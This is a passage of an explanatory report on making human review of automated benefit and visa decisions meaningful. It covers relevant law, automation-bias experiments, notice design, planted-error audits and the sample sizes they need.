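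The same process can give one applicant a human decision and another an automated one, and the person who most needs a review is the least likely to get it. A manager reads the green files because one of those applicants may soon join the team, but has no such reason to read the red ones.

The regulator did not publish how many employers fell short, and those that volunteered may not be typical. Employers with a poor process might have been less willing to take part, in which case shortcomings would be more common among employers generally. Benefits offices also differ from employers because an appeal tribunal may later examine an officer's refusal, while a rejected job applicant usually hears nothing more. But an agency has a reason to check approvals more closely than refusals, since approvals cost money that auditors may ask about, while a wrong refusal costs the agency nothing unless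 the recipient challenges it.

Agencies should be slow to trust their own descriptions of their systems. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), which assesses the likely effects of the new draft, cites a survey in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its output and only 2 per cent reported no oversight. It also infers that solely automated decisions are uncommon because many systems keep some human involvement. That inference relies on the kind of self-description that the recruitment findings, published the same month, give reason to doubt. By November 2025 the British government's public register listed more than 100 algorithmic tools, including ones for benefit fraud and tax investigations. An agency could test each tool by counting how many of last month's refusals were issued after an officer had opened the file.

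That question can be hard to answer. The Dutch tax authority, for example, uses more than 100 tools to select cases for checks. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), a letter asking the government for a plan to assess the tools, notes that some had no human intervention and that the tax authority did not know whether others did. For more than half of the tools, the criteria were based on general experience or had no documented basis.

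This finding is weaker than the one about recruitment, because selecting a tax return for a check differs from refusing a benefit. The regulator accepted that a person need not step in before a selection that has no significant effect on anyone, provided that significant effects, such as a delayed payment, follow only after meaningful human intervention. Still, an authority that cannot say whether a person was involved would struggle to prove that any involvement was meaningful.

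### Explanations that do not depend on the threshold

GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions depends on the same threshold. The Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

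That idea would work well in a templated notice. The heating refusal could include the sentence "Without the payment from M. Keller, you would have qualified." The Court also ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must submit the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. An agency that buys its software from a contractor may also face trade secrecy claims.

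This right would not have applied, however, if a person had meaningfully reviewed the credit check. Two newer sets of rules give people an explanation even when an officer makes the final decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to assess benefit claims or visa applications. If such a decision significantly harms someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Marsh's approval would not remove this right. But the Act does not cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so Florida's 1991 mainframe would probably fall outside it.

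Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) drew on this article to work out what intervention should achieve. But the article concerns what the system *allows* a reviewer to do, so Marsh's software might satisfy it with a prominent "reject" button that Marsh hardly ever has time to use.

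Under the Act as adopted, Articles 14 and 86 both apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and visas. The proposal did not postpone Article 86, but that article covers only systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk, so its practical starting date is uncertain. Since the proposal needed the approval of Parliament and the Council, an agency should check its deadline in the current consolidated text.

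Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, last updated in June 2025, also covers systems that only help an officer decide. It applies to nearly all federal departments. According to the legal news site Mondaq, a department must give notice before it uses such a system, publish an explanation of how the system works, and document the decisions the system makes or assists. The department must also give each person a meaningful explanation of how and why it reached the decision.

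The Directive is government policy rather than law, so a breach does not automatically invalidate a refusal, though a court may consider the breach when deciding whether the refusal was reasonable. Whether the Directive applies also depends on how a department classifies its tools. Canada's immigration department treats AI summaries as everyday administration, so in its view an applicant like Kémy Adé would have no right under the Directive to learn what a summary contained, even if the officer had read nothing else.

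## Designing the notice and the review

The legal tests leave agencies to design their own letters, screens and workloads. An agency that wants Marsh's approval to be meaningful must change both the recipient's letter and the work Marsh does before it goes out. The letter is easier to change, because software can enforce most of the improvements.

### A letter the recipient can recalculate

When a decision applies a fixed rule, the notice has to print every value compared under that rule, as Florida's letters now largely do. The programmer links each blank in the template to the field used to apply the rule, because a separate copy can stop matching the original, as Florida's table of legal citations did.

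An agency can test this automatically with a second, very small program that reads only the finished letter, applies the rule to the printed values, and holds the letter back if it can't reach the same result. This would have stopped every Florida letter that consisted of "Your household income is too high", because those letters gave no figures to apply the rule to. It would not have caught the mistakes about A.V., because the figures the department used did put the family over the limit, and only her mother could have seen that they were wrong.

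An agency could defeat the purpose of individualised reasons by printing forty figures and leaving the recipient to find the one that mattered. This is harder to do if the notice has to begin with the decisive fact and what would have changed the result.

For decisions that need judgement, an officer has to fill in the template's blank. The software can refuse to accept a reason code until the officer has entered the fact it depends on. Selecting "The course appears redundant" would open a box asking which earlier course covered the same ground. Florida's code 290, "Eligibility requirements not met", would be unusable under this system because no particular fact would fill its box. Entering the fact would add perhaps a minute per refusal. Officers in a hurry will type "see file" or start choosing whichever code requires the least detail, so somebody has to read a sample of what they enter.

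The system should also save the basis of the decision when the officer makes it: the values, the documents they came from, the version of the rule, the code and the final text. If a language model helped, the system should save its input and output too. Florida's call-centre agents could then have seen which limit the program had used, and Kémy Adé's lawyer could have seen where the robot panels came from. As with Chinook's deleted notes, keeping this record means storing more personal data, which the agency can limit by discarding the record once no appeal is possible or pending. The record must be unalterable, or staff may tidy it up once a dispute begins. Even then it won't capture a hunch that the officer never wrote down.

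### Testing the letters and the codes

Agencies can test a letter before they send it out. They could give volunteers who resemble the real recipients an invented household's papers and a refusal that contains one mistake, then ask what they would send in to dispute it. The agency could then compare the share who pick the right document with the old wording and with the new.

Asking people whether they find the letter clear or fair does not measure whether they can recognise a wrong decision. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, found that explaining an algorithm's decision increased people's trust more than giving access to the algorithm, though the effects varied with the type of decision. Trust is welcome when the decision is right, but a reassuring letter may persuade the recipient of a wrong decision not to object. An agency could also get a flattering result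 by testing only correct decisions or recruiting its own staff as readers.

Checking the codes requires someone to compare each code in a monthly random sample of sent notices with the file. Florida's reviewers received a monthly sample for years but never checked the code. The sample has to be large enough to detect errors reliably. If 3 per cent of codes were wrong, a sample of 100 would still contain no wrong ones about one time in twenty. An office that prints 100,000 notices a day could therefore find no errors in its sample while sending some 3,000 notices with wrong codes daily. A rarely used code could be wrong every time and hardly ever appear in the sample, so each code needs its own sample. The team that chose the codes shouldn't draw the samples.

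### Deciding before seeing the proposal

Marsh's screen opens with a drafted refusal. It could instead open with the file, have Marsh record a decision and the fact behind it, and only then show what the program proposed. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement and makes people think.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such devices on 199 people recruited online. The participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to choose first, wait 30 seconds, or click to ask for help. These are the shares who identified the right ingredient:

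| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The three devices that forced people to think reversed a little under half of the drop in performance caused by seeing bad advice. The devices did not differ significantly in effect, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than the other two. People gave the poorest ratings to the designs that protected them best.

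A newer experiment is closer to an official's work, and its results are less encouraging. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants from witness statements. In the last of three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the witnesses. Of the people who judged before seeing that assessment, 66 per cent were right, against 37 per cent of those who saw it first. The first group then saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change their judgement. At that step, 43 per cent of them were right, against 34 per cent of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

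Judging first made people less accurate when the AI was right. Only 35 per cent of those who judged first got both of those cases right, against 63 per cent of those who had seen the AI's view.

A second experiment with 260 people used cases with very clear testimony. When the testimony pointed to innocence and the AI's assessment pointed to guilt, people who had seen the assessment first rated the defendant's guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 for those who had not.

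Recording the first view therefore seems worthwhile only if the office protects it. If Marsh and the program disagree, the file should go to a second officer who has seen neither answer, rather than back to Marsh with the program's draft attached. The draft letter also has to stay hidden, because a well-written refusal is itself a proposed decision.

This takes a lot of time, because Marsh has to read every file and the software saves little except typing. It is also easy to cheat, since an officer who knows that most applications fail can enter "refuse" without reading the file and usually match the program. Requiring officers to enter the deciding fact along with the verdict makes that harder.

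Both experiments used members of the public with little at stake. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* found that automation bias was much weaker, or absent, where experts did a task from their own work. If that holds for officers, hiding the proposal from them would prevent less bias. But the doctors who missed two thirds of the errors in drafted replies were also doing their own job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so an agency can't infer its own officers' error rate from other people's experiments.

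### Equal effort for yes and no

In many offices, approving a draft takes one click, while rejecting it means writing an explanation and perhaps asking a supervisor. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such an imbalance. They had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Half the workers only had to mark wrong figures as wrong, while the others also had to type in the right ones.

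The people with the extra work rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also threw out fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy hardly differed (68 per cent with the extra work, 66 per cent without), but the harm may not be equal. When the drafts are refusals, a missed error harms the recipient, whereas a needless rejection means the office has to take a second look.

The obvious remedy is to ask officers for a reason whether they accept or reject the draft. Beck and colleagues did not test that, so the case for it is inferred from their finding that people avoid the option with more work. But officers would soon paste "I agree with the draft", so it would be better to ask for the strongest point in the applicant's favour and why it fails. At a minute each, 200 such answers would take three hours and twenty minutes of Marsh's day. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing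 Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can overload people and make them perform worse.

Beck and colleagues promised a bonus to the most accurate tenth of some groups, but those groups did no better, perhaps because the bonus was only 75 pence. The type of error mattered far more. People caught 82 per cent of misspelt figures and about 77 per cent of figures copied from the wrong cell. They caught 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the rules, even though every screen had a summary of the rules at the bottom.

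Counting M. Keller's £750 as "regular" is an error of that last kind, so displaying rule 6 beside the bank statement may do little. The screen could instead prompt Marsh to record how many times Keller has paid, and over how many months. These questions are about the page in front of Marsh, and law students answered questions of this type well when they checked debt claims with a list.

### Time, editing and the log

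If an officer can read a heating application in six minutes, they can read 75 in a day of seven and a half hours. Reading 200 would take 20 hours, or nearly three officers' working days. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, says that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" (Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*).

More time does not guarantee better checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes the earlier evidence on time pressure and automation bias as mixed and suggests that the effect depends on the task. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, time and accuracy were unrelated in a simple comparison, though slower workers did somewhat better once the researchers allowed for age, attitudes and other differences. Officers still need some time to weigh a document, so a caseload limit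 is a minimum condition. Managers can get round the limit by counting an average, which hides the hard files among the easy ones, and officers can leave a file open while they do something else.

Officers also need to be able to edit the text. Ian Celantano could not even view the letter that misled Pintarich. But officers who can edit everything may misstate an appeal deadline, so a sensible template locks the paragraphs on the law and appeal rights and lets them edit the reasons.

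All of this depends on a log of the documents the officer opened, the officer's initial view, the program's proposal, the final decision and the reasons. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's audit toolkit, recommends recording what reviewers considered as well as what they decided. Officers who know about the log can click through every document without reading, so the log is more reliable as evidence that an officer skipped a document than as evidence that the officer read it.

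A log is more useful when the agency compares it with results. Agudo and colleagues cite figures for RisCanvi, a program that rates prisoners in Catalonia by their risk of reoffending. Officials depart from its rating 3.2 per cent of the time, yet only 18 per cent of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Closer supervision may have kept some of the others from reoffending, so 18 per cent may understate the ratings' accuracy. Still, agreement of nearly 97 per cent with such a tool ought to prompt questions, and the officials probably did not know the figure, because the system doesn't show it to them.

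### Planted errors

Airports test more directly whether people are looking. Software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows that the item was artificial. Otherwise, it records a miss. The screener then examines the bag again without the added image.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million tests in which 728 screeners at a European airport were shown artificial images of threats over four years. The airport also sent people through with real prohibited items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the artificial images had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of catching these people. Planting threats may also improve detection, because people tend to overlook things they rarely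 see.

An office could do the same with closed cases whose right answer is known. It would change one thing in the draft, such as an income figure, or leave out the applicant's explanation of a loan, and then put the case in Marsh's queue. The software must stop the letter after Marsh decides, because no real person should receive a planted mistake. The British regulator's toolkit includes a similar idea called "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

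The airport's experience shows several ways this can go wrong. Screeners scored higher on artificial images than on real items, so a planted-error score of 90 per cent doesn't mean that Marsh catches 90 per cent of real errors. In an earlier study, screeners thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. Scores rose over the four years, either because people improved or because they came to recognise the pictures. Officers could likewise learn to spot an old case by its date, and warn each other. An agency could also inflate its scores by planting errors that almost everybody finds, such as spelling mistakes.

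The detection rate alone can also mislead, because an officer who rejects every draft will catch every planted error. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that some cabin-bag screeners never raised an alarm when there was no artificial threat on the screen, while one did so for 19 per cent of bags. Some of those alarms may have been for genuine threats. The tests for checked luggage included harmless bags, which allowed a proper count of false alarms. An office should likewise mix in drafts it knows to be correct, and report both the share of planted errors caught and the share of correct drafts rejected.

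### How many errors to plant

Let *p* be the share of planted errors that Marsh would catch in the long run. If the agency plants *n* of them, the usual 95 per cent margin of error around Marsh's score is:

> margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Setting the margin at ten percentage points and solving for *n* gives:

> n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 384 × p × (1 − p)

| Marsh's true detection rate | Planted errors needed |
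|---|---|
| One third | 86 |
| 50% | 97 |
| 80% | 62 |
| 90% | 35 |

The agency doesn't know *p* in advance, so it should plan for the worst case, a sample of 97. The formula is also unreliable for small samples when the rate is close to 100 per cent, which is another reason not to stop at 35. If Marsh catches 65 of the 97, the score is 67 per cent, and the true rate probably lies between about 58 and 76 per cent.

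If 2 per cent of drafts contained planted errors, Marsh would see four a day at the present pace and reach 97 in five weeks. At 75 files a day, reaching 97 would take about 13 weeks. At six minutes each, the tests would take less than ten hours of Marsh's time, plus the work of preparing the cases.

Narrowing the margin of error from ten points to five takes about 385 tests, four times as many. Each type of error also needs a separate estimate, with 97 tests for each at the ten-point margin. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, an equal mix of misspelt figures and errors about the rules would have given an average of 56 or 57 per cent, which describes neither type. Giving ten officers ten tests each would produce a rough figure for the office but show almost nothing about any one officer, because the margin on ten tests can exceed 30 points.

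Buser and colleagues concluded that about 100 tests per screener, with hard enough images, were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores comes from real differences between screeners and the rest from luck. That is adequate for comparing groups, but they recommend at least 0.8 before sending an individual for retraining. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 tests, depending on the half-year. An agency that disciplined Marsh after 97 planted errors would be acting on weak evidence.

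### Second decisions on a random sample

Planted errors reveal only the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought to plant. To find others, an agency can draw a random sample of finished cases, including unchallenged ones, and have another officer decide each from the file without seeing the first result. The audit of debt judgments in Los Angeles worked similarly and found defects that appeals would rarely have revealed.

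When two officers disagree about a fixed rule, one of them has usually made a mistake, but two careful officers may differ on a judgement such as whether a student will go home. For such judgements, the agency needs to know how often pairs of officers disagree when neither has used the software, and look for a rise above that level. Two officers can also agree and both be wrong, for example if the file lacks the April bank statement.

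The check requires a second officer to read each sampled case in full. With 100 cases and a disagreement rate of 10 per cent, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, which is precise enough to detect a serious problem. Offices can spoil the check by telling the second officer the first result or by letting managers leave out awkward files.

### The administrative Turing test

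In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine could count as thinking if a judge, exchanging typed messages with it and with a person, could not tell them apart. *What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) adapts this idea to government decisions. An official and a program each draft a decision in the same case. A senior official, who doesn't know which draft is the program's, chooses the more convincing one, corrects it and signs it. The finished decision then goes into the program's training data.

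They also suggest a cheaper arrangement that splits the caseload at random, so that people draft some decisions from scratch and the program drafts the rest. Either way, people keep adding new reasoning to the system. Without it, a program trained on old decisions would keep repeating them. Their example is a Danish law that compensates parents who stay at home with a seriously ill child. Doctors come to recognise new illnesses, and a program trained only on past refusals would be slow to reflect this.

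They argue more broadly that the law should require the same thing of a machine as of a person, namely reasons that connect the facts to the rule. They see no more need to explain a program's mathematics than an officer's brain activity. This is persuasive with regard to the recipient's ability to appeal. But they also note that Danish law requires the reasons to be the true ones, and a blind reading can't establish that, because a model may write convincing arguments for an outcome it reached on other grounds.

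Olsen and colleagues propose the test but report no trial results. Its main weakness is that the senior official may reward fluency, the danger that the Polish judges saw in machine-drafted rulings. The official therefore needs the file, and should first mark each draft for wrong facts and ignored arguments. The result also depends on the standard of comparison, since a program would easily pass against the three stock sentences in Khosravi's refusal.

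Producing both a human and a machine draft for every case would wipe out the savings, so an agency would probably run the test on a sample. A small sample would make the test easy to fudge. If assessors identify the machine's draft in six of ten trials, they may or may not be guessing, yet the agency could announce that its software is indistinguishable from its staff. With 97 trials, the same calculation as for planted errors gives a margin of ten percentage points either side of the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The comparison would also be invalid if officials quietly used a chatbot to write the "human" draft.

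### Whether to keep the reviewer

Green doubts that better design can make human review work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), he examines 41 policies and finds that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect. He also finds that the policies make bad tools look respectable, since an agency can point to its reviewer when it ought to fix or abandon the software. The officer then takes the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

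He would shift scrutiny from individual decisions to the institution. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that kind of decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review the agency's case for the tool. He would base the roles of people and software on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

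Marsh's 160 unread approvals are the kind of review Green has in mind, but the evidence is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. The law students caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the child welfare hotline staff were less likely to follow scores that were wrong. Green can reply that an agency with such results should publish them and so pass his test. Planting errors would be a good way to get those results. But his remedy has weaknesses too. An agency's justification can become boilerplate, and last year's public consultation does little to help a woman whose loan from her brother was recorded as income.

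Others would stop pretending that a person decides and automate openly. The program decides, the letter discloses this and gives full reasons, and a person reconsiders quickly on request. The British regulator treats this as a legitimate alternative to consistent human involvement. It suits a late application, where Marsh adds nothing by comparing two dates and putting Marsh's name on the letter would only mislead the applicant about who decided.

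Even a fixed rule can produce wrong decisions if its data are wrong, as happened to A.V. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 people a week, 50 of them wrongly, and one in ten of those 50 appeals. Even if every appeal succeeds, 45 wrong refusals stand each week. So open automation still needs a second decision on a sample of the refusals that nobody appeals. Writing to people before refusing them would also help, for example: "We counted £750 from M. Keller as regular income. If this is wrong, tell us by 14 May."

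Khosravi's application is a much worse candidate for automation. A program would need a threshold for when a course is "redundant", and no person would consider her hotel until the appeal, when the machine's reasons would already be on the screen. The people in Agudo and colleagues' experiments did badly in that position.

The strongest argument for having a person make every decision is that an officer can respond to facts no rule-maker foresaw. Many people also feel that the state owes them a hearing from someone who can be persuaded. This argument seems right for visas like Khosravi's, provided that the officer reads the file and decides before any software proposes an answer. Those conditions matter because a human officer ticked the boxes in her case. The argument is weaker for income limits. Many of Florida's errors could begin with caseworkers copying and typing figures by hand, and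 a program that took wages straight from a verified payslip would avoid mistyped wages.

Most schemes mix rules and judgement, and the software can separate them. In the heating case, the program can calculate the outcome with and without Keller's payment and find that the result depends on whether the payment was regular. It can send Marsh that one question with the bank statement and Keller's explanation, but no suggested answer. If the answer would not change the result, Marsh need not see the case. Marsh then has fewer files, each with a question that needs judgement. The agency still controls which questions go to a person, and a manager with a backlog could quietly redefine "regular" as "over £500". Publishing the list of questions that the program settles by itself would at least let outsiders notice such a change.
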